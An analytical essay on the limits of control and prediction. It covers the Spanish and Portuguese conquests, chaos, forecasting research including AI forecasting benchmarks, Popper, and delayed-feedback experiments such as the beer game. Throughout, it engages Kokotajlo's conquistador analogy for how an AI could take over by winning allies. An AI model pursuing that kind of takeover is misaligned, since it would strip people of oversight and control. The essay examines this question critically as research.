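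Recent historians also object to the question of how so few Spaniards beat such large empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the subject and calls the question misleading. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, between one in 200 and one in 80 of the attackers were Spanish. The Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons for fighting. Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck reviews, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. Restall now regrets writing of "native allies", since local leaders often initiated the alliances.

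Kokotajlo's account is compatible with this. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a "diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A leader who wins one fight attracts allies for the next, and defeated rivals may join too. In an invented example where each victory triples an army, 500 men would become 121,500 after five victories ($500 \times 3^5$). The size of the first landing party is therefore a poor guide to how large the conquering force could become.

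But the historians' account doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling the Tlaxcalans and not the other way round, which is Kokotajlo's best question. One possible explanation is Spanish cunning. Another is that more Spaniards kept arriving by sea while epidemics kept killing the Tlaxcalans.

Matthew Barnett's main objection to Kokotajlo's post was that smallpox had destroyed the American empires' ability to resist. He argued that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans were not similarly vulnerable to disease. Kokotajlo replied that the empires had been so much larger than the invading forces that they would have remained far stronger even after losing 90% of their strength. An empire that was 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong. Barnett thought that losing 90% of the *people* would reduce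 an empire's strength by far more than 90%, because the survivors could no longer organise themselves. If the empire lost 99.9% of its strength, it would be only ten times as strong as the invaders, and a victory by armoured horsemen would be much less surprising.

The Mexican evidence supports each of them in part. McCaa finds that smallpox killed well under half the population in 1520, so the 90% figure is much too high for the war itself. The toll he finds is still far above what was usual in Europe, contrary to Francis Brooks's earlier argument that the outbreak was mild. The disease also killed leaders, as Barnett supposed. Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, died of it after ruling for about eighty days, and his young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns. It also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had been Cortés's strongest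 supporter. Cortés reported that towns whose chiefs had died asked him to choose new ones, which gave him authority he had done nothing to earn.

Kokotajlo also points out that Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage before smallpox reached the mainland, but Cortés had also lost the city before smallpox reached it in September or October 1520. His success without the epidemic lasted about seven months and ended in a rout. Further reading persuaded Kokotajlo that Cortés would have had better than a one in ten chance even without the disease. Restall could accept that figure, since it still allows a chance of failure of almost nine in ten.

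Albuquerque won without an epidemic, which Kokotajlo takes to show that disease helped in the Americas but wasn't strictly necessary. Barnett answers that Albuquerque took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro took empires. Barnett seems to be right that this matters, because the Portuguese relied on excellent warships and could supply a walled harbour by sea, advantages that helped them much less a hundred miles inland. Their success shows that a small force can hold valuable places without help from disease, but we can't infer from it whether Pizarro could have conquered an Inca empire that hadn't suffered an epidemic.

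The success rate of such attempts is also hard to estimate. Kokotajlo argued in his post against the idea that the conquistadors failed many times and succeeded only a few. Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and mentions early attempts on Yucatán, campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca and a journey into the Amazon. Kokotajlo later estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around and mostly starved. These failures don't refute his claim, which is that small forces *occasionally* win, but any estimate of how likely a small force is to win has to include them.

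### The conquerors lose their prizes

Cortés wanted to govern what he had conquered, and he briefly did. The king recognised him as governor and captain general in 1522. *Fiestas Fit for a King* (Hughes, 2023) describes how the Crown then removed his powers in stages. The Crown set up a high court to take over his judicial duties in 1527, made him a marquis with a large hereditary estate in 1529, and installed a viceroy to govern on the king's behalf in 1535. Cortés kept his wealth and a mostly honorary title, and still believed he should be governor.

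Pizarro defeated the Inca empire with 168 men, then quarrelled over Cuzco with his partner, Diego de Almagro. Pizarro's brother Hernando had Almagro executed in 1538. Three years later, about twenty of Almagro's Spanish supporters broke into Pizarro's house in Lima and killed him.

The surviving conquistadors and their heirs wanted to become a hereditary nobility. Their wealth came from encomiendas, royal grants that entitled a settler to labour and tribute from the people of a particular area. Reformers such as the friar Bartolomé de las Casas told Charles V that the settlers were destroying the indigenous people. In the New Laws of 1542, he banned the enslavement of indigenous people, banned new encomiendas and ordered existing ones to revert to the Crown when their holders died.

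In Peru the settlers rebelled under Pizarro's brother Gonzalo. In 1546 they defeated and beheaded the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. By then Charles had withdrawn the ban on inheritance. His next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, arrived with few soldiers but with the power to pardon. In 1548 most of Gonzalo's army deserted to him on the battlefield, and La Gasca executed Gonzalo. The Crown regained Peru, but only after giving up part of its plans there.

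The same conflict reached Mexico City in 1565. The viceroy had died the year before, and settlers had heard that the king would soon stop them from passing on their encomiendas. Cortés's son Martín had inherited his father's estate and, Hughes reports, had ordered a silver seal as large as the king's, with a crown and an inscription that falsely called him a duke. At a masked party in his honour, a settler named Alonso de Ávila dressed as an indigenous king, and guests allegedly crowned Martín king of New Spain, the Spanish name for Mexico. High court judges later examined even the crowns painted on the banquet pitchers as evidence of treason.

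The judges had Ávila beheaded in 1566, forty-five years after Tenochtitlan fell. Martín, the conqueror's heir, ended up in Spain, where he lost much of his property for some years. Historians still don't know whether there was a real plot. Thousands of pages of testimony contradict one another, and some scholars think the judges framed the settlers. Either way, Martín could not safely own a seal that looked too much like the king's.

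Albuquerque's success is easier to check, because his aim was to stop spices from reaching Europe by other routes. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan by then. His men attacked the walls with ladders, which broke under their weight, and he had to withdraw. He died in 1515, shortly after learning that the king had replaced him with a rival. Portuguese patrols disrupted the Red Sea trade for a few decades, but by the 1560s Venice was again buying large amounts of pepper through Egypt.

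### Deaths and silver

None of these leaders wanted the people they conquered to die out, if only because they meant to live off their labour. Nobody knows how many people lived in Mexico before they came. *Demographic Disaster in Mexico* sets out estimates by different scholars:

| Estimate by | Population in 1519 (millions) | Population in 1595 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblat | 4.5 | 3.5 |
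| Aguirre-Beltrán | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Zambardino | 5–10 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Cook and Simpson | 10.5 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Cook and Borah | 18–30 | 1.4 |

Estimates of the fall in population range from 22% to about 95%, mainly because the starting figures differ so much. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) quotes a 1978 atlas that bases its estimate on a comparison of Mexico with similar societies elsewhere. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah instead worked backwards from tribute records, which meant guessing how many people each payment represented. For Peru, Noble David Cook's much-cited estimate is that the population fell from about 9 million in 1520 to about 600,000 a century later, and the earlier figure is again mostly inference.

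Later epidemics may have killed more people than the smallpox of 1520. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, put deaths from smallpox at 5 to 8 million and deaths in the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 at 7 to 17 million. These figures are too high if Rosenblat was right that only 4.5 million people lived in Mexico to begin with. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspect that the later epidemics were a native haemorrhagic fever that rodents spread and drought made worse, which would mean that Europeans might not have brought the disease. But *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* treats the cause as still unknown.

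Researchers also disagree about how much of the population decline disease explains by itself. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts the view that people died because they had never been exposed to these infections with the view that killing, lost infrastructure and falling birth rates caused much of the decline. The two views are partly compatible, because hungry and overworked people are more likely to die of infections.

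The Spaniards did not intend the deaths, but they had reason to expect them. By 1520 war, forced labour and disease had nearly wiped out the people of the Caribbean islands, which is why Cortés's licence required him to bring back captives. Cortés compared the smallpox in Mexico with what had happened on the islands. The Spaniards could not have stopped smallpox even if they had foreseen it, but they could have given up forced labour, and most of them continued to use it.

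Silver had effects that were harder to foresee. After the Spaniards opened the mines of Potosí in 1545 and Zacatecas in 1546, thousands of tonnes of silver crossed the Atlantic. By most estimates, Spanish prices rose threefold to fourfold over the sixteenth century, or about 1.1% to 1.4% a year. Economic historians disagree about how much of this rise the silver caused, because prices had started to climb before Potosí opened and Europe's population was growing. In 1556 the theologian Martín de Azpilcueta explained that money bought less in Spain because there was more of it. His explanation came about a decade after the mines opened, but the Crown was paying for wars with silver and had little wish to bring in less.

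The silver didn't make the Crown solvent either, and Philip II stopped payments to his lenders four times. In 2022, Carlos Charotti, Nuno Palma and João Pereira dos Santos compared Spain with a weighted average of other European economies that had resembled it before the silver came. By 1600 income per person in Spain was about 40% higher than this average, but by 1750 it was about 40% lower. A comparison over 250 years can't rule out other causes of Spain's decline. If the estimates are roughly right, though, an adviser in 1600 would have judged the silver a great success.

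### What the Crown kept

Individual conquerors lost control, but the Spanish Crown held most of its American empire for about three centuries. This is a serious objection to concluding from Cortés and Pizarro that power can't last. An institution can replace a viceroy who dies and divide authority so that no governor becomes another Cortés. Settlers also needed the king's approval to hold their titles and land securely, so the Crown had the kind of authority that Patel describes, even with few soldiers nearby.

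The Crown meets the definition of control fairly well on the question of who ruled. It wanted to keep the territory and did, recovering its position after the rebellion in Peru and the scare in Mexico. It also influenced how people lived long after its rule ended. Most Mexicans still speak Spanish and most are Catholic, while Brazilians speak Portuguese, which is good evidence that a different ruler would have produced a different result.

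Spain had much weaker control over what happened inside the empire. For a long time the Spaniards collected tribute through local elites and left much of the existing order in place. Restall calls it a myth that the conquest was soon complete, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Dyck notes that, according to recent scholarship, indigenous people also reworked the Catholicism they had received. The New Laws were supposed to protect indigenous people, but their population kept falling for decades. The Crown did eventually curb the encomiendas, which was easier because so many of the people who had paid the tribute were dead.

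The conquered didn't gain the control that their conquerors lost. The Tlaxcalans succeeded in destroying an old enemy and kept some privileges under Spanish rule, but the Spaniards broke their treaties with them. By the time this was clear, the Tlaxcalans were too few to do much about it.

Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821. The viceroy had sent an officer, Agustín de Iturbide, to crush the rebels in the south, but Iturbide allied with them instead. The next year he had himself crowned emperor, and he ruled for ten months.

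## How far ahead outcomes can be predicted

An adviser in 1600 who expected silver to keep Spain rich would probably have been wrong by 1750. A cleverer adviser might have foreseen the decline, unless it depended on events that nobody could have predicted in 1600. Far enough ahead, forecasters can rely only on a *base rate*, the frequency with which such things have happened before. For Spain, this would be the share of rich countries that are still rich 150 years later. The *prediction horizon* is the point beyond which even the best forecast is no more accurate than the base rate. If cleverer people can extend that horizon a long way, the claim that intelligence brings control becomes much stronger.

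### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses school geometry to calculate how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted. He imagines three disks at the corners of a triangle, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. A ball rolls among the disks without friction and bounces off each one at the same angle at which it hits.

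Suppose that the player's aim is off by a small distance $d$. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least $d/R$. Turning a mirror turns the reflected beam by twice the angle, so the ball leaves at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to the expected path. It then travels at least a distance $L$ to the next disk, by which point the real and expected paths are at least

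$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

apart. The next bounce multiplies the error by five again, so after $n$ bounces it has grown to at least $5^n d$. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it is the main feature of a *chaotic* system. The rules of the table contain no randomness at all. The ball is unpredictable only because nobody can measure its starting point perfectly.

Let $D$ be the largest error that the player can tolerate. Setting $5^n d = D$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon, in bounces:

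$$n = \frac{\ln(D/d)}{\ln 5}$$

If the player can tolerate an error of 2 cm, the radius of a disk, the horizon depends on the first measurement like this:

| Error at the start | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 bounces |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 bounces |

Each measurement in the table is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, but lets the player predict only about four more bounces. After 12 bounces, an atom-sized error has grown to 2.4 cm, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it completely. In practice, the player would be able to predict fewer bounces, because errors grow faster when a ball hits a disk off-centre.

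The width of an atom is a sensible practical limit on measurement, since the ball and the disks have surfaces made of atoms, but Heninger overstates the case by treating it as a limit in principle. Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which restricts how precisely anyone can know both the position and the speed of an object. For an 80-gram ball rolling at a metre a second, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit at around 22 bounces, ten more than measuring to the width of an atom would allow. This hardly helps the player, who would have to measure more than ten million times more finely than the width of an atom to predict those extra bounces.

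### Where extra skill pays off

Barak and Edelman think much of the real world behaves roughly like this. In their account, a forecaster's error grows the further ahead they look, until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, extra skill doesn't help. The pinball table has the same pattern. If one player measures the ball to 0.1 millimetres and a rival measures it to 0.1 micrometres, both can follow it for three bounces, but only the rival can follow it for the next four. From the eighth bounce onwards neither can, even though the rival's measurement is a thousand times more precise.

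*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses weather as its measured example of the limits of prediction. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered in 1961 that a tiny difference in starting conditions can ruin a long forecast. He had restarted a simulated atmosphere from a printout that rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and within a couple of simulated months the new run bore no resemblance to the old one. Modern simulations are good for a few days. After about ten, according to the paper, they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

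Forecasters have slowly extended this horizon. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in 2015 that useful forecasts had been reaching about one day further ahead per decade. Heninger and Johnson guess that the gains are steady because computing power grows exponentially, but so does the difficulty of forecasting further ahead. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by as much as five days, to a limit of about two weeks.

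That limit may not be final. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model and got forecasts with some skill beyond 30 days. However, they chose the adjustments using data on the later weather, which no forecaster has in advance. Other researchers have also found that models of this kind don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

The larger weakness in the argument is that how far ahead a system can be predicted depends on what is being predicted. Forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in Stockholm on a given day next January, but they know that January will be colder than July. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the *statistics* of a chaotic system long after they can no longer predict its exact state. The exceptions they list are systems whose statistics drift unpredictably and systems that can settle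 into several different patterns depending on how they started. Both exceptions seem to apply to human societies. An insurer can predict next year's deaths in a large city quite well, but an epidemic would make that prediction wrong.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that a superhuman planner would need only one long-range strategy that works. Diminishing returns on average don't rule that out. And since Barak and Edelman don't claim that economies or governments meet the formal definition of chaos, the comparison with weather can only suggest where the horizon for human affairs might be. Finding it requires collecting forecasts and waiting to compare them with what happens.

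### Experts, amateurs and the next five years

From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked, for example, whether a leader would fall or a country's growth would speed up, mostly within one to five years. He compared the forecasters' accuracy with that of people from other fields and of simple rules, such as assuming that past rates of change would continue.

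In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) clarify that the experts did beat a chimpanzee throwing darts. Many people remember the result as proof that experts do no better than the chimpanzee, and the columnist Tim Harford repeats that version in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*. The experts had trouble beating base rates, and specialists struggled to do better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Accuracy also fell as events got further away, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject.

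From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments in which teams competed on questions about world politics, most of which were settled within a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some in reasoning about probability, put some into teams, and each year named the top 2% or so "superforecasters".

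The project also measured how much intelligence helped. Mellers and colleagues gave ability tests to 743 of the volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. People who did better on a test of abstract reasoning made more accurate forecasts, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so the test by itself accounted for around 4% of the differences in accuracy. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork also helped. How often people revised their forecasts predicted accuracy much better than any ability test, partly because someone who revises late has seen more news.

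The 4% figure probably understates the role of ability. The volunteers were already above average in intelligence, and a narrower range of scores lowers a correlation, just as height would poorly predict success among professional basketball players. Even among these able people, slightly better reasoning made a modest difference to how well they predicted outcomes.

A different comparison from the same project makes skill look more valuable. Superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days as ordinary volunteers did at 60, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. We can't determine from this one comparison whether skill adds a fixed amount to the horizon, as better measurement does in pinball, or multiplies it. If it adds a fixed amount, the best forecasters gain about eight months,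 which is trivial on the scale of a century. If it multiplies the horizon by five, a ten-year horizon would become fifty years.

### Forecasts over decades

There is little evidence about longer periods. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into historical long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to score. Forecasters who do state a date and a probability often retire or die before they can learn whether they were right.

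Some of Tetlock's forecasts avoided the problem because in 1988 and 1997 he had asked people to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. He could not score all of them until 2022. The forecasters predicted which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons and had tested one, and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to give the forecasters a fair chance, so they chose subjects that change slowly and used only outcomes that occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

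Specialists predicted more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead. *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock et al.) later described this as the surprise finding. Specialists had no advantage on borders, even in the short run, and accuracy on that subject fell faster with time. Their advantage on nuclear weapons was somewhat fragile, since the researchers found that it would have grown if Iran had got the bomb before 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

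Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. Some questions were also easy, since forecasters needed no special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. Still, the study is evidence against the view that all forecasts over decades are worthless.

It also helps that a long-range forecaster can estimate a risk without dating an event. An engineer who can't say when a house will slide down a hill may still know how the danger builds up over time. If something has a chance $f$ of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

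$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war would compound to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. People who apply the 1% figure to these longer periods badly underestimate the risk. Such estimates are useful for trying to make war less likely, but less useful for predicting what Europe will look like in 2126, because they don't establish whether a war will happen or what would follow if it did.

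Even long discussion may not bring forecasters to agree when there is no outcome yet to settle the argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters spent four months debating threats to humanity's survival, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists started out more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much.

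### Machines reach the human level

AI systems now allow another test of how much extra ability improves forecasts, because they can read and calculate far more than any person. In October 2025 they were still less accurate than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasts, while the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (0 or 1), so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

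By July 2026, AI systems had nearly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. Harford gives overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the general public. Epoch AI explains that a score of 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100 to perfect foresight.

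The superforecasters last made forecasts for this comparison in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists further complaints, including that a company that enters many systems will eventually get a good score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point about luck is fair. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

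AI systems have also done well in open competition. In September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Metaculus (2026), which runs the contest, had projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms nonetheless compares such wins to exhibition matches.

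Daniel Reeves argues that people already forecast close to the limit of what is possible, which would leave AI little room to do better. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. Scott Alexander replies, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that leagues match teams evenly to keep games exciting. Moving from the simple model to the market improved the forecasts half as much as learning how good the two teams were. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than the best humans. If he is right, AI will predict next year better than any person can, but that won't show how well it can predict the next century. ForecastBench ranks a system about 50 days after it enters, so a new system's rank depends mostly on very short-range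 questions.

Control also requires governments to predict what would happen under each policy they could choose, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did much worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, will Y happen?") than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead, because it may not show what causes what. For example, if voters turn to the opposition when the economy is bad, a forecaster can rightly expect an opposition win to come with a weak economy, although the win would not cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a computer game modelled on Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch the result, which they cannot do with a real country.

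### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show without any data that long-range forecasts of history must fail. He put the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against thinkers who claimed, as Comte and Marx had, to know the laws by which societies develop. It runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
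2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second premise by arguing that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results, because a result it worked out today would no longer be a future one. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the idea with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When his friends ask what a wheel is, he describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents it.

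Popper's proof seems to rule out predicting the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but people can sometimes predict that a discovery will come, and roughly when. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He was close to right, although he could not have described the manufacturing methods engineers would be using by the end of that decade. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting what someone else will learn. For example, a teacher can predict what her pupils will understand next year because she already understands it herself. But nobody already knows what humanity will discover, so this exception doesn't help to forecast it.

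Recent forecasts about AI support Popper's argument more than Moore's forecast does. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. The blog lists this forecast among their failures. Some experts attribute the misses to one long run of bad luck, since they all concern the same underlying trend. But the method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well in most fields, seems to work worst where new knowledge is arriving fastest.

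The first premise is plainly true of farming, steam engines and vaccines, but not of everything. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 is already alive, so demographers can predict a good deal about how many there will be. Popper allowed predictions of this kind, where new knowledge makes little difference.

Popper's conclusion is too strong even if both premises are granted. An outcome can be predictable even when the discoveries leading to it are not, if many different discoveries would produce it. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, so the loss of any one of these men would probably have changed when the idea appeared more than the idea itself. Even weakened, Popper's argument is a serious obstacle to choosing a society's trajectory, because outcomes further ahead depend more on knowledge that nobody has yet.

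### Steering without foresight

The best reply to these limits is that people can often get what they want without predicting how it will happen. Heninger describes how professional pinball players trap the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, so the ball spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. He takes this as further evidence of a ceiling, since players have to avoid the chaos.

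Readers on the forum LessWrong took the skill of professional players as a refutation of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. One comment quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. On this view, being unable to predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces does not limit a player's score.

The horizon formula helps to explain why. Suppose that a player can see the ball and nudge it back on course after every $k$ bounces. To keep the error below $D$, the player needs to place the ball to within $D/5^k$. With a tolerance of 2 cm, a nudge after every bounce must be accurate to 4 mm, which a child could manage. A nudge after every third bounce must be accurate to 0.16 mm, and a nudge after every twelfth to less than the width of an atom. The horizon therefore limits how long the player can wait between nudges.

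Another comment argues more generally that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. The superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but magnets with fairly simple controllers hold it in place because they respond even faster. The comment also suggests changing the problem. A player who cares only about the score could move the ball with a magnet or open the back of the machine. Similarly, people can reduce the damage from hurricanes they can't prevent by ending subsidies for houses on the coast.

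An outcome can be predicted much more reliably than any of the steps towards it. When the world chess champion plays a club member, a beginner who is watching can't predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. The beginner can still be almost certain that the champion will win. The champion adapts to whatever the opponent does, so many different games end the same way.

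But this certainty depends on the opponent. If two champions play each other, nobody knows who will win, although both are superb at steering the game. For two years Cortés resembled the champion, turning one emergency after another to his advantage. He then had to deal with the Crown, which was also pursuing its own goals, had more resources and could wait.

Steering also depends on seeing the results of an action in time to correct it. The harm from Spain's reliance on silver may have taken more than a century to appear. An actor who sees results only after the prediction horizon has passed is like a pinball player who looks away for twelve bounces. Experiments on feedback have found that even much shorter delays cause trouble. Correcting a mistake also requires surviving it, which a country whose ruler starts a nuclear war may not do.

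Steering requires some prediction even with perfect feedback. A thermostat works without a weather forecast, but only because turning on the heater predictably warms the room. Some of the LessWrong readers argue that chaos makes steering easier, since a tiny push in the right place can have an enormous effect. That is true for someone who knows the state of the system well enough to find the right place. Anyone else who pushes will change the future without choosing the result, so they have power but not control, in the terms used for Cortés and the others.

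Finally, someone has to keep pursuing the same goal. In chess, the goal is fixed and the same player pursues it for the whole game. A statesman with a plan for the next two centuries has to leave nearly all of the decisions to successors, and if they want something else, they will use their skill to take the country away from his goal.

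## Experiments on steering systems that respond with a delay

People who see the effect of each action at once can steer without long forecasts, as a pinball player does by nudging the ball after every bounce. But a mayor who builds houses or a manager who orders stock may wait months to see the effect. For more than half a century, researchers and teachers have put people in charge of simulated firms, towns and countries with such delays built in. The results give some evidence of how well people steer when feedback comes late, and whether intelligent people do it better.

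### What delay does to a correction

In feedback control, a person measures the gap between how things are and how she wants them, acts to shrink it, and measures again. Someone can hammer a nail this way without understanding the physics, because she sees the result of each blow immediately. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987), a working paper that became a well-known article two years later, applies the same routine to a restaurant, where food takes time to arrive. A diner who orders whenever she is still hungry will order another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

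A shower with a long pipe allows us to put numbers on this. Let $g(t)$ be how many degrees too cold the water is at step $t$. At each step the bather turns the tap by a fraction $a$ of the gap she feels, but a turn takes three steps to reach her. The gap then follows

$$g(t+1) = g(t) - a\,g(t-2).$$

Suppose the water was fine until it suddenly became 10 degrees too cold. The table shows what happens if she corrects the whole gap each time, corrects 30% of it each time, or corrects the whole gap after subtracting the effect of earlier turns that has not yet reached her. Negative numbers mean the water is too hot.

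| Step | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction ($a = 1$) | 10 | 10 | 0 | −20 | 10 | 40 | −70 | 140 |
| Partial correction ($a = 0.3$) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 | −2.6 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Full correction, counting earlier turns | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With full correction, she feels water that is 10 degrees too cold at steps 0, 1 and 2, and turns the tap by 10 degrees each time. The first turn solves the problem at step 3. The other two then arrive and make the water 20 degrees too hot, so she turns the tap back too far, and each swing is larger than the last. (A real tap would soon reach its stop.)

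A gentler response works, but slowly. At 30% the water overshoots by 2.6 degrees and stays within one degree of the target from step 11. With this delay, the swings die out only if $a$ is below about 0.62. If a turn took six steps to take effect, the limit would be about 0.28. With a longer delay, she has to respond more weakly and put up with cold water for longer.

She can avoid this trade-off by keeping track of what she has already done. Let $u(t)$ be the turn she makes at step $t$. The rule in the last row of the table is

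$$u(t) = g(t) - u(t-1) - u(t-2).$$

At step 0 she turns the tap to make the water 10 degrees warmer. At steps 1 and 2 the water is still 10 degrees too cold, but she does nothing because the correction is on its way. From step 3 on, the water is at the right temperature.

This works only if she knows how long the pipe is. If she thinks a turn takes two steps to arrive, she will fail to count the older of her two unfinished corrections. The swings then return, and by step 10 the water is 20 degrees too cold and getting worse. A more accurate model of the shower gives her control that she could not get by turning the tap harder.

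### The beer game

Sterman tested whether people keep track in this way. He used a board game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where management students had played it for nearly three decades. Four players run a beer supply chain. A retailer sells to customers and orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, the players decide only how many cases to order, and the beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Storing a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar a week. Every player puts a dollar into a kitty for the team with the lowest costs. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

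Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

This one change disrupted the whole chain. The 44 players in the eleven games Sterman analysed were MIT students and business executives. The typical player ran out of beer and owed as many as 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25, then had about 40 cases in stock a few weeks later. The swings grew along the chain towards the factory, where orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than eight.

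Teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule would have cost with the same limited information. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by testing many of them on the actual pattern of demand, which the players didn't know. On the other hand, he dropped 37 other games because of bookkeeping errors, which may have made the players look better, since the worst-performing teams made slightly more of these errors.

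To see what the players were doing wrong, Sterman fitted a formula to each one's orders:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected sales} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{beer on order})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, like $a$ in the shower, and $\beta$ is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in orders. Setting both numbers to 1 gave the lowest costs, and corresponds to the bather correcting the whole gap and counting her earlier turns. The players' average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order.

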